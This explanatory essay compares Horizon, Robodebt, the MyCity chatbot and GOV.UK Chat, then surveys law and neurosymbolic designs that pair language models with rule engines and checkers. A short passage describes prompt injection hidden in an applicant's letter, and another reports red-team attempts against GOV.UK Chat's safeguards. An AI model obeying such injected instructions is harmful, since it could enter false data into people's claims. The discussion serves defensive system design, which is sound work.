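Like the allowance program, Horizon followed instructions that people had written, but it was far larger and connected thousands of branches to central computers. Some of its defects appeared only in certain conditions. One, named the Dalmellington bug after a Scottish branch, could record the same delivery of cash several times if the screen froze and the user pressed Enter again. The branch then appeared to have received more cash than it had. Other branches could use the same software for years without meeting this fault, so their correct accounts were little evidence that a particular shortfall was real.

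Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* describes how the Post Office relied in court on a legal presumption that computers work correctly. English law previously required anyone using computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the evidence. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing this requirement. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, a presumption of correct operation replaced it in 2000. If the defence can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working.

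Subpostmasters could rarely show this, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records and employed the people who understood them. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, calls the burden unmanageable for defendants and adds that even a software expert may struggle to explain a system that works as a black box or keeps learning. A defendant might therefore find it even harder to challenge evidence from a generative model.

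In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption. Thimbleby (2025) was still proposing a replacement that December in *A framework to update the Common Law presumption*, and the government does not appear to have changed the rule since.

In December 2019 the High Court judge Mr Justice Fraser ruled, in a case brought by subpostmasters, that software errors could have caused shortfalls in their accounts. Correcting the software could not undo the subpostmasters' convictions, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of them together. Victims had received more than £1.2 billion by the time the Post Office published *We apologise unreservedly*, its response to the first volume of the inquiry's report. The final report has been delayed repeatedly. *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, published on the Post Office Scandal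 website, gave September 2026 as the earliest possible date and described even that as unlikely. Police are waiting for the report before they recommend criminal charges.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City released its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners find the rules that applied to them. Reporters from The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, tested it by comparing its answers with the law. The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported that the chatbot said employers could take workers' tips and landlords could reject tenants because of their source of income. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the chatbot also got the minimum wage wrong and said shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

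Only some of these errors recurred. When reporters at Quartz repeated the question about tenants who receive rental assistance, the chatbot answered correctly, but it answered their question about tips incorrectly, as it had for The Markup. Someone who tested each question only once could have concluded that the chatbot was reliable on housing law.

The reporters did not need access to the software to find the errors, because anyone who knew the law could spot them. Business owners who used the chatbot because they did not know the law were much less able to spot them.

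Eric Adams, the mayor at the time, admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online, according to the Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The city added warnings against treating the chatbot's output as legal advice. Staff also improved some answers and, according to The Markup, appeared to limit which questions the chatbot would answer. But in March 2025 the city extended the chatbot to cover government services in general. That December, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot was still in beta testing and appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information.

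Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and estimated that it had cost about half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, about 22 months after the first report of its errors.

The city council had meanwhile passed a law creating an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the risks of the city's systems and handle complaints from the public. The office was due to open by June 2026. In July, City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign that it existed, although the budget included money for six employees.

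### GOV.UK Chat

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) tested its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, for more than two years before releasing it. The chatbot answers questions about public services using guidance from the government's website. In an early pilot, GDS invited 1,000 people to use it. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that nearly 70 per cent of 157 survey respondents found the answers useful, but that the answers were not accurate enough to meet GDS's requirements for the site.

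The later design limits what the language model does. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and the official record, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, describe these steps:

1. A program looks for common forms of personal data, such as email addresses and card numbers, and rejects any question that contains them. Another filter blocks inappropriate questions.
2. A language model decides whether the message is a greeting, a request for advice, a question about government guidance or something else.
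3. For a question about guidance, a search program finds relevant passages among about 700,000 from some 100,000 pages.
4. The language model writes an answer based on these passages, and the system adds links to the pages.
5. A further language model checks the answer's quality and tone and whether it gives advice. The system withholds an answer that fails.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) ran two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in an app over four weeks. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76 per cent in the earliest benchmark to 90 per cent in the latest. The assessors applied a demanding standard and often counted an answer as inaccurate if it covered only part of the question.

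Chat also answered 88 per cent of the questions within its scope. If 90 per cent of those answers were accurate, Chat answered about 79 of every 100 such questions accurately, answered nine wrongly or incompletely, and left 12 unanswered. This is only an estimate, because GDS may have measured the two rates on different sets of questions.

Some of the other results are weaker evidence than they seem. GDS reports that 73 per cent of surveyed app users found Chat useful, but it analysed only 45 responses, which gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The chatbot's safeguards stopped all 508 attempts to trick it into an inappropriate response. If these attempts had been a random sample, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, and attackers can invent methods that nobody used in the pilots.

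The Government Digital Service (GDS) made Chat available to users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without publicity, and launched it officially on 14 May. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions in those seven weeks, and that performance matched the recent pilot. GDS plans to test ways of adding Chat to the main website later in 2026.

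Outside experts at the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tested Chat on common tax questions in May and found errors. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (LITRG, 2026) reports a correct and useful answer about bank interest, but a serious mistake about giving a house to a sister. Chat answered that no capital gains tax would be due, but tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax. The group suspected that Chat's accuracy on tax was below 90 per cent, though its sample was small.

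Another tax expert, Dan Neidle, asked Chat whether a £1,000 rise from a salary of £99,000 would affect his tax-free childcare. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports that Chat told him he would remain eligible because the scheme has no upper income limit. Parents lose eligibility if their income exceeds £100,000. Someone earning exactly that amount would still qualify, but Chat's reason was false and could mislead anyone earning slightly more.

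The minister for digital government, Ian Murray, defended Chat as "much more accurate than the human context". To support this claim, GDS would have to give call-centre staff the same questions and mark their answers by the same standard.

GDS cannot correct the answer about the sister's house the way an office corrects a tax threshold. Chat covers so much guidance that its developers rule out fixes aimed at single questions. They have to improve the search, the instructions or the model, and then test whether other answers have become worse.

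### The four cases compared

| | Robodebt | Horizon | MyCity | GOV.UK Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the error lay | The averaging rule | Faults in the code, and the use of its figures as proof | Generated answers that contradicted the law | Generated answers that were false or left out conditions |
| Did it repeat identically? | Yes, for the same income figures | Only when the same conditions recurred | Sometimes | Not necessarily, since a model generates each answer |
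| Who could detect it? | Anyone who knew the rule and a claimant's fortnightly income | Mainly the Post Office and Fujitsu | Anyone who knew the law | Anyone who compared the answer carefully with the guidance |
| Could people get an explanation or appeal? | The rule was easy to explain, but letters explained little and claimants had to disprove the debt | Defendants had to challenge the computer evidence in court | No decision to appeal against, only a warning about errors | Links to sources, but no appeal |
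| How was it repaired? | The government ended averaging and cancelled the debts | Software fixes, court rulings, quashed convictions and compensation | Warnings and limits on questions, then removal | Changes to the whole system, followed by new tests |

Robodebt and Horizon did far more harm than the chatbots, but this does not show that rule-based systems are more dangerous in general. The Australian government used Robodebt to demand money and the Post Office used Horizon's figures to prosecute people, whereas the chatbots only provided information. These four cases are well known because something went wrong or because the government published its tests, while thousands of ordinary benefit and tax programs attract no attention. The cases show that readable rules are not enough to keep people safe, but they do not disprove the claim that rule-based systems fail less often.

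Robodebt repeated one bad rule, which produced hundreds of thousands of wrong debts but also made the damage easier to reverse. Once the government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could identify every debt based on it. GDS keeps Chat's questions and answers for 12 months, but someone would have to check the answers one by one to find the errors. Even then, GDS would not know which users had acted on a wrong answer.

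Explanation was hardest in the Horizon cases, even though Horizon was not a learned system. A subpostmaster needed to know why the computer showed a particular shortfall, but only other people had the records that might explain it. A trace helps someone accused of owing money only if they have a right to obtain it.

The official record for GOV.UK Chat provides no route of appeal because the tool makes no decisions, but its users can still lose money. Its terms and conditions (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK Chat*, 2025) make users responsible for checking its answers. Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* explains that someone who follows a wrong answer still owes the tax and may face a penalty. The tax authority may be bound by its own incorrect advice if relying on that advice was reasonable and enforcing the law would be an abuse of power. Which? thinks this argument is unlikely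 to succeed because Chat repeatedly tells users to check the guidance. A tax reform group suggests taking screenshots of the answers.

Generative models also assist with decisions. The UK's Home Office uses two such tools in asylum cases, one to summarise the case and one to search for policy. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, based on a six-month investigation by the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group, reports that claimants do not learn that a model has summarised their case. It also reports that Home Office experts checked only 0.3 per cent of the summaries produced between April and July 2026. A claimant can appeal against a refusal, but will find it hard to challenge an error in a summary they do not know exists.

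### Relying on wrong advice

Both warnings and human review depend on people noticing when a model is wrong. In the early GOV.UK Chat pilot, however, some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name, even though the chat service was less reliable than the website.

Chatbots also rarely signal uncertainty. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, gave language models more than 22,000 prompts about public services. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the models rarely said they did not know an answer. The article also cites the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which found that people tend to follow incorrect automated advice because they overlook signs of error or think the system's judgement is better than their own.

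In a randomised trial of this tendency, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT but did not have to follow them. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. These doctors scored about 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

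The trial was small, and doctors working on written cases may behave differently from officials who process benefit claims. However, the participants had professional knowledge and recent training, which most users of a public chatbot lack. Errors were common in the experiment, whereas an officer who has read 50 correct drafts in a row may check the next one less carefully. A more accurate model could therefore make each remaining error harder to catch.

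Treating an officer's approval as proof that someone had checked a draft would therefore be risky for the allowance office. The office could measure how well officers review drafts by adding a few with known errors to their work and removing them before any letter went out. It could also ask officers to decide how to treat the mother's 7,000 before seeing the model's answer.

### What the law covers

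The European Union's AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI. Article 3 requires, among other things, that a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. According to Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, the definition should not cover systems that carry out operations automatically using rules defined only by people.

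For this reason, the Act probably would not cover the allowance program, an accounting system like Horizon, or a scheme like Robodebt, which divided one number by another and compared the result with a third.

The Act covers some symbolic systems. The same recital includes systems that infer from encoded knowledge, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example. MYCIN would therefore probably count as AI, although people wrote all its rules. The boundary is unclear because a benefits program can also chain rules to reach a conclusion.

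The Act classes AI systems as high-risk when public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim those benefits. Developers and users of these systems must meet requirements on risk management, records, accuracy and human oversight. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions about them.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as benefits, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

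How a system is built matters more under the Act than it does to the person affected. A model that learned to identify overpayments would have to meet the high-risk requirements, while a hand-written averaging rule could take money from the same people without meeting any of them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation partly fills this gap by restricting decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest solely on automated processing, whatever the technology. But it may not apply if an official makes the final decision, even if that official usually accepts the computer's result.

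A chatbot such as MyCity would meet the EU's definition of AI, but giving general information about business rules is not in itself a high-risk use. The main duty would be to tell people they were dealing with an AI system.

Canada's federal government instead regulates automated systems based on the decisions they are used for. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the directive covers automated systems, "including AI", that make or support decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests. A system like Robodebt would therefore be covered, however simple its rules.

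Before a department puts a system into use, it must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The answers place the system on one of four levels, from level I, where a decision's effects are slight and brief, to level IV, where they are severe and permanent. Higher levels have stricter requirements, including more independent review and a final decision made by a human. The directive also requires departments to notify the people affected, give them a meaningful explanation and tell them how to challenge the decision. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the responsibility of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

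An impact assessment of Robodebt might have prompted the right questions, such as whether the government could lawfully infer fortnightly income from an annual total. But the department that wants a system also answers the assessment's questions, and Australian officials had ignored advice that the scheme might be unlawful. Publishing an assessment lets outsiders object, though they may not have the power to stop the system. *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a submission by the campaign group AIGS Canada, calls for continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases (structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe).

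The directive also has gaps in scope. It binds federal departments, so it does not cover a city's chatbot. A federal chatbot that only explained published guidance might not count as making or supporting a decision. Older systems can also fall outside the directive, since the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* refers to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. Horizon's figures became dangerous when the Post Office used them as evidence of crime, but an accounting system like it could fall outside both laws because people wrote its rules and its purpose was to keep accounts.

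## Hybrids in which a model reads and rules decide

The allowance program calculates awards reliably but cannot read a letter. A language model can read the letter but may get the award wrong. One kind of hybrid system divides the work between them in three steps:

1. A learned model reads the open-ended input and fills in a fixed set of fields.
2. A person, usually the applicant or an officer, may confirm the entries.
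3. A rule engine or solver calculates the result from the entries and records a trace.

### The letter as input

Suppose the office gives the woman's letter to a language model and asks it for the three entries on the form. Her residence and income of 260 are easy to find. The savings entry depends on how the model treats the 7,000 that her mother put in her account for a roof repair.

| | The 7,000 does not count | The 7,000 counts |
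|---|---|---|
| Savings entered | 4,000 | 11,000 |
| Eligible (limit 10,000) | yes | no |
| Weekly award | 90 | 0 |

The arithmetic is certain in both columns, so the outcome depends on how the model read the letter. The trace shows no error whether the model read it correctly or not, just as it wouldn't show a clerk's mistake in filling in the form. An auditor could find a misreading only if the office also stored the letter and the sentence each entry was based on.

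The office can make the model's task easier by separating facts from legal questions. It could replace the savings field with two others, "money in the applicant's accounts" and "money held for someone else". The model would enter 11,000 and 7,000, both facts from the letter, and a written rule would determine whether money held for a relative counts. Officials would then decide the question once for everybody. This separation works only for distinctions the office has foreseen, so the model also needs a way to mark an entry as unclear and send the letter to an officer.

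The design also limits the damage from prompt injection. An applicant who hid instructions in her letter could make the model enter false information, but she could have typed the same information on the form. She could not make the engine award more than 120 a week, because no set of entries produces a higher amount.

### How reading errors add up

Real claims often need more than three entries. Suppose a claim has twelve, the model reads each correctly 99 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent. All twelve would be right in 88.6 per cent of claims (0.99^12). Out of 100,000 claims, about 11,400 would contain at least one wrong entry. To reduce this to 1,000, the model would have to read each entry correctly about 99.92 per cent of the time.

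Errors may cluster in the same confusing letters. With an error rate of 1 per cent per field, the number of affected claims could range from 1,000, if all the errors fell in the same claims, to 12,000, if no claim had more than one. The office therefore has to measure how often a whole claim is right, as well as the accuracy of each field. Some wrong entries make no difference to the award. For example, an income of 150 misread as 180 is still below the threshold of 200.

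Having applicants confirm the entries can remove many of these errors. The table assumes that applicants correct 80 per cent of the wrong entries. The last row also assumes that they change one in a thousand right entries to a wrong one.

| | Wrong entries per field | Claims with a wrong entry, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | 1 per cent | 11,400 |
| Applicants correct 80 per cent of errors | 0.2 per cent | 2,400 |
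| The same, with some new mistakes | 0.3 per cent | 3,500 |

The 80 per cent is only an illustration, and an office would have to measure the real figure. Applicants know their own income, so they may spot a misread number that an officer would miss. But they may approve a long list without reading it, and they have little reason to report an error in their favour.

The woman can confirm that her mother gave her 7,000 for a roof, but she cannot be expected to know whether the money legally counts as savings. The office should therefore ask her to confirm the facts, including whose money it is. If it showed her only "savings: 4,000", she might approve the entry in good faith, and the office could later accuse her of a false statement.

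### Pricing the errors of a tax assistant

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested this kind of hybrid on 100 invented tax cases. The cases come from SARA, a dataset based on nine sections of US tax law that its makers edited to remove ambiguity. People had already translated the sections and cases by hand into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, so the correct tax was known. The researchers compared three methods:

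1. **Direct.** The model reads the law and the case and works out the tax itself.
2. **Model writes rules and facts.** The model translates both the relevant law and the case into Prolog, and a solver runs the program.
3. **Hand-written rules.** The solver already has the law in Prolog. The model translates only the facts of the case, using five similar cases as examples.

The third method is closest to the allowance example. In the second and third methods, a program that fails to run properly or takes more than ten seconds counts as a refusal to answer.

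Jurayj and colleagues then assign a dollar cost to each outcome. If the system overstates the tax, the cost is the amount overpaid. If it understates the tax by more than $5,000 and by more than 10 per cent of the amount due, the cost is a penalty of 20 per cent of the shortfall. Other understatements cost nothing. A refusal costs $270, the average cost to an American of filing a tax return. The average cost over all cases is the *break-even price*, the lowest fee at which a company could cover its customers' losses, leaving aside the small cost of running the model.

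| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Refused | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Direct | 48 | 52 | 0 | $533 |
| GPT-4.1 | Model writes rules and facts | 39 | 31 | 30 | $229 |
| GPT-4.1 | Hand-written rules | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |
| o3 | Direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3 | Model writes rules and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| o3 | Hand-written rules | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60 |
| GPT-5 | Direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
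| GPT-5 | Model writes rules and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5 | Hand-written rules | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |

All three models got the most answers right with hand-written rules, but they still got between eight and 13 wrong. The rules were correct and the cases unambiguous, so these errors must have come from translating the facts.

The size of errors matters as much as their number. With hand-written rules, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had almost the same error counts, but their prices were $248 and $16. Five refusals account for $13.50 of each price, so the errors cost an average of about $234 per case for GPT-4.1 and $2 for GPT-5. The GPT-4.1 figure is very uncertain (±$342) because a few large errors can dominate the average.

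The researchers also tried accepting an answer only if two attempts agreed. With hand-written rules, this reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from nine to six but doubled its refusals to ten and raised the price from $15.78 to $29.28. (The paper's discussion attributes the $15.78 to the version with two attempts, but its results table gives that price for a single attempt.) The five extra refusals account for the whole $13.50 increase, so avoiding three errors did not lower the price under this formula.

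Only one combination gave no wrong answers. It accepted GPT-4.1's answer only when the model's direct calculation matched the result from the hand-written rules. It answered 47 cases correctly and refused the other 53. With so few answers, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

A benefits office could not use the tax formula's error costs. The formula assigns no cost to a small understatement, but underpaying an applicant by 90 a week could leave her unable to pay her rent. The office would have to decide how serious each kind of error is for the people affected before choosing between the methods.

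### Wrong facts and wrong rules

In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) examined why such translations fail. They gave models difficult cases on tax, airline baggage fees, housing and immigration. For each case, the models had to either write both the rules and the facts in Prolog or answer directly.

On the 35 hardest tax cases, o3 did best, getting 44 per cent right by writing Prolog. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better when it answered directly (41 per cent) than when it wrote Prolog without worked examples (22 per cent). The margins of error are about 15 percentage points, so small differences mean little, and newer models have since replaced all of those tested. In general, writing programs led to more refusals and answering directly led to more wrong results.

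Dou and colleagues also classified the errors in cases that three OpenAI models failed on every attempt. For tax calculations without worked examples, 52 per cent of the errors were wrong facts (such as the wrong filing status), 35 per cent were wrong rules, and 13 per cent were mistakes in arithmetic or thresholds. In housing law, more than nine in ten errors came from applying the wrong rule. Hand-written rules would prevent most wrong-rule errors, but they cannot correct a wrong filing status.

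Models can also fail to find the relevant rule in a long statute. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) let models look up parts of the law as they needed them. This improved the best results, but weaker models often did worse on numerical tasks while processing far more text.

### Letting a model draft the rules once

Writing rules by hand is slow and expensive. The US government's Direct File system for tax returns cost $16 million and took more than two years to build, according to an official audit cited in *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026). In another hybrid design, a language model drafts the rules once and experts review them before use. The model then takes no part in calculating individual awards.

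When a model reads and rules decide, a misread letter affects one claim, while a wrong rule affects every claim it applies to, as Robodebt's averaging did. But reviewers have to find a wrong rule only once, and tests at each threshold can expose many such mistakes before anyone files a claim.

Han and colleagues tested models' ability to draft such rules from US tax forms and their official instructions. Their system works as follows:

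1. A program finds every box, or cell, on the form and creates an empty function for each one that needs a calculation.
2. A language model fills in the functions from the instructions. The complete program has more than 10,000 lines of Lean, a language that people also use for mathematical proofs.
3. The system runs the program on sample tax returns and compares every cell with the expected value.
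4. If a cell is wrong, the model rewrites its function, and the system runs the samples again.
5. The researchers freeze the program and test it on returns that accountants prepared separately.

Comparing every cell helps locate a mistake, because a wrong final amount could come from any step in a chain of calculations. The longest chain in this study had 30 steps. The table gives GPT-6's results on the 2025 forms.

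| Method | Returns with every checked cell right |
|---|---|
| Model calculates the return directly | 38 per cent |
| The same, with web search | 66 per cent |
| Model writes the program in one pass | 95 per cent |
| Program after repair | 100 per cent |

The two pairs of results may not cover the same returns, because the percentages for direct calculation are consistent with a test of 50 returns and those for the 2025 programs with a test of 40. Even if GPT-6 with web search had failed on all ten extra returns, it would have been right on at most 83 per cent of the other 40, so the programs would still be ahead.

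A perfect score on 40 returns is also limited evidence. If the 40 were a random sample, the program could still be wrong on about 7 per cent of real returns. The sample returns used for repair covered only 44 per cent of the program's *branches*, the alternative paths it follows depending on a taxpayer's circumstances. The test returns covered 73 per cent, so more than a quarter of the branches went untested.

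The researchers also found errors of this kind in the program by Claude Opus 5.5. They picked 50 of its cells at random and used Claude Code to compare each with a reference version, either proving that the two always agreed or finding an input on which they differed. Claude Code proved agreement for 43 cells and found differences in seven. Six of these were errors by Claude Opus 5.5, although about 98 per cent of the program's cell values had been right on the test returns. The seventh was an error in the reference version, which used an amount of $400,000 for some widowed taxpayers where the instructions set $200,000.

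One wrong function can make many results wrong. On the forms for 2024, GPT-5.5 wrote the wrong formula for the line that calculates a refund, so every return with a refund was wrong and only 35 per cent of all returns passed. The repair process had not corrected the formula, which is a good reason for experts to test rules before an office uses them.

Han and colleagues relied on returns prepared by people and did not ask lawyers to approve the code. Having lawyers read the code would be a weak check, since most of the law students willing to certify a piece of Catala code had missed a planted error. Experts could test the code better by choosing unusual cases and working out the right results independently.

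Tax forms are also easier to translate than most law, because they are written as step-by-step instructions for ordinary taxpayers. If those instructions misstate the statute, the program will too. Neither this study nor *DeonticBench* tested benefits law, where terms such as "savings" may need more interpretation.

### A robot that plans with symbols

In robotics, too, a learned model can turn camera images into facts and a planner can decide what to do. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared such a hybrid with learned models that turn images and instructions directly into movements. A simulated robot arm had to solve a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle by moving a stack of blocks from one platform to another, one block at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one.

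With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts and the best other model in 34 per cent. With four blocks, which neither kind of system had practised, the hybrid succeeded in 78 per cent of attempts and the other models always failed. Training the hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy.

The hybrid learned the puzzle's rules for its planner from 50 demonstrations of picking up a block and placing it, but the researchers gave it considerable structure. People had labelled the steps between one arrangement of blocks and the next, and the data specified which steps were possible. From this information, a solver worked out a set of actions, each with conditions for using it and effects on the blocks. At test time, the user supplied the starting arrangement and the goal, and an ordinary planning program found the sequence of moves. A separately trained detector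 located the blocks, and small networks controlled the arm.

The other two models had more demonstrations, 300 in all, and half were complete solutions. One received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi". The second received the steps of a correct plan one at a time, but it also failed with four blocks. The hybrid's success must therefore have depended on more than its plan, including its detector and its narrow, separately trained movement skills.

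Errors also accumulate here, as they do across the fields of a claim. Three blocks need at least seven moves, and four need at least 15. If every move had the same independent chance of failure, a success rate of 95 per cent over seven moves would fall to about 90 per cent over 15. The actual rate was 78 per cent, so individual moves were probably also harder with four blocks.

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a similar advantage for robots that have to explore their surroundings. A model that processes images and text describes the starting situation, and explicit rules about actions limit the plan. In this setup, small open models performed substantially better than larger models that chose actions directly.

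In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, treats the Tufts study as support for hybrids. He also cautions that hybrids do not solve every problem and that the Tufts system was built for a single purpose. A general system would have to work out for itself what structure a new task needs.

### Lenat and Marcus's proposal and the reply

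Three years earlier, Lenat and Marcus had proposed joining language models to Cyc, a large collection of hand-written common-sense rules. Cyc can justify its conclusions, which a language model cannot do reliably, but Cyc handles ordinary English less well than a language model does. In their proposal, the model translates English into CycL, Cyc's formal language, and Cyc derives further conclusions that either system can turn back into English.

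Lenat and Marcus tried the translation step with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on a question asking whether "you" had touched something blue in the French capital on a particular day. The result looked like proper CycL, but it had a date touching the object, and nothing stood for "you". They thought that repairing such a draft might still be easier for Cyc than translating the English without one.

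They also suggested training the model on Cyc's rules. Cyc can already translate these into English, so developers could ask the model to translate the English back into CycL and correct its mistakes by comparing its output with the original rules. They did not measure how well any of this would work.

Software can automatically detect some bad translations, such as one that says a date is touching something, because dates cannot touch anything. It cannot detect that a savings entry of 11,000 should be 4,000, because both amounts are possible. In *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) accept the case for explicit reasoning but consider Cyc too complex, and propose a rule engine with far fewer mechanisms.

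The main reply is that stronger models may need less help. *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this claim. It compares small networks trained for each task with large general models given only instructions, each supplying facts to a fixed program. The largest general models did better than the trained networks at extracting family relationships from text and describing objects in pictures. They did worse at reading handwritten digits and identifying leaves, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

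The trained networks could also learn to enter wrong facts that happened to produce the right answer, because their training checked only the program's answer. In one test, a network described a leaf's edge, shape and texture, and a program used the description to name the species. Ten people examined cases in which the network had led to the right name but a general model had not. They disagreed with the network's description of the edge 59 per cent of the time and of the shape 60 per cent of the time.

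An office could make the same mistake if it trained a model only on past awards. High savings, high income and living abroad can each produce an award of zero, so the model could enter the wrong reason and still appear correct. The woman would then receive a false explanation, and the error could show up in her award if the savings limit later changed.

Stein and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash was more accurate with a program than without one, and steadier as the problems became longer. They do not conclude that models can do without the program. Gemini 2.0 Flash is now old, but the tax results for GPT-6 follow the same pattern. GPT-6 needed little help to write a program, and its first draft for the 2024 forms got all 51 test returns right, but the model made far more errors when it calculated returns directly.

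Current assistants are also hybrids, because they can write and run a program while answering a question. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, point out that the reliability of such a system depends on which tool the model chooses and how it uses the results. A wrong early choice can cause more errors in later steps. An office can take this choice away from the model by having an ordinary program send every completed set of entries to the same rule engine and copy the award into the reply.

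## Hybrids in which a model proposes and a checker decides

An office can also let a language model write a complete answer and have a separate program check it before anyone relies on it. A rejected answer goes back to the model for another attempt or on to a member of staff. The model's errors waste time but do no other harm if the checker never accepts a wrong answer, a condition that mathematics comes closest to meeting.

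### Proofs that a computer checks

People can also write mathematical statements and proofs in Lean, the language that Han and colleagues used for their tax programs. Lean's *kernel* is a small program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. For example, to show that the sum of two even numbers 2m and 2n is even, where m and n are whole numbers, a proof has to supply a whole number k such that 2m + 2n = 2k. If a model proposes k = m + n, the kernel can confirm the equation, but if the model proposes k = m × n, no valid steps lead to the equation and the kernel rejects the proof.

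A model can fail to prove a theorem a thousand times and still succeed on the next attempt. Better models prove more theorems, but an accepted proof is equally reliable whichever model wrote it. *Position* (2026), which argues for symbolic checkers, cites a system that solved 95 per cent of the formally stated competition problems in miniF2F. The Lean kernel certified every accepted step.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it has not made public, and described them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, OpenAI cautions that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so mathematicians have to check those arguments themselves. Where there is a Lean proof, Lean's kernel has checked the steps, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript.

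Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have tried to prove it since the eighteenth century. If a model wrote "odd numbers" instead of "primes" in the formal statement, the proof would take one line, because any even number n is the sum of n − 1 and 1. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, but the proof would not establish Goldbach's conjecture. This mistake is easy to spot, but a statement in research mathematics may depend on dozens of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can make the statement much easier to prove.

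An office could instead ask a second language model to judge the first one's work. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) tested this on 206 computer programs. The judge gave a verdict on every program, and 72 per cent of its verdicts were right. It rejected 56 of the 103 correct programs but accepted only two of the 103 incorrect ones. The paper's own system abstains unless it can support its verdict with a proof, and 92 per cent of its verdicts were right. Its errors presumably came from translating the programs or their specifications into formal language.

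### Checking answers against a written policy

A policy in ordinary language also needs translating before a program can check anything against it. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, presented Automated Reasoning checks (ARC), which Amazon offers to companies that run chatbots. ARC works as follows:

1. A language model translates the policy into variables and logical rules. A solver looks for contradictions among the rules, and experts can review them.
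2. Three language models separately translate a customer's question and the chatbot's answer into premises and a conclusion.
3. A solver compares the translations. In the strictest setting, ARC refuses the answer unless all three translations support the same claim.
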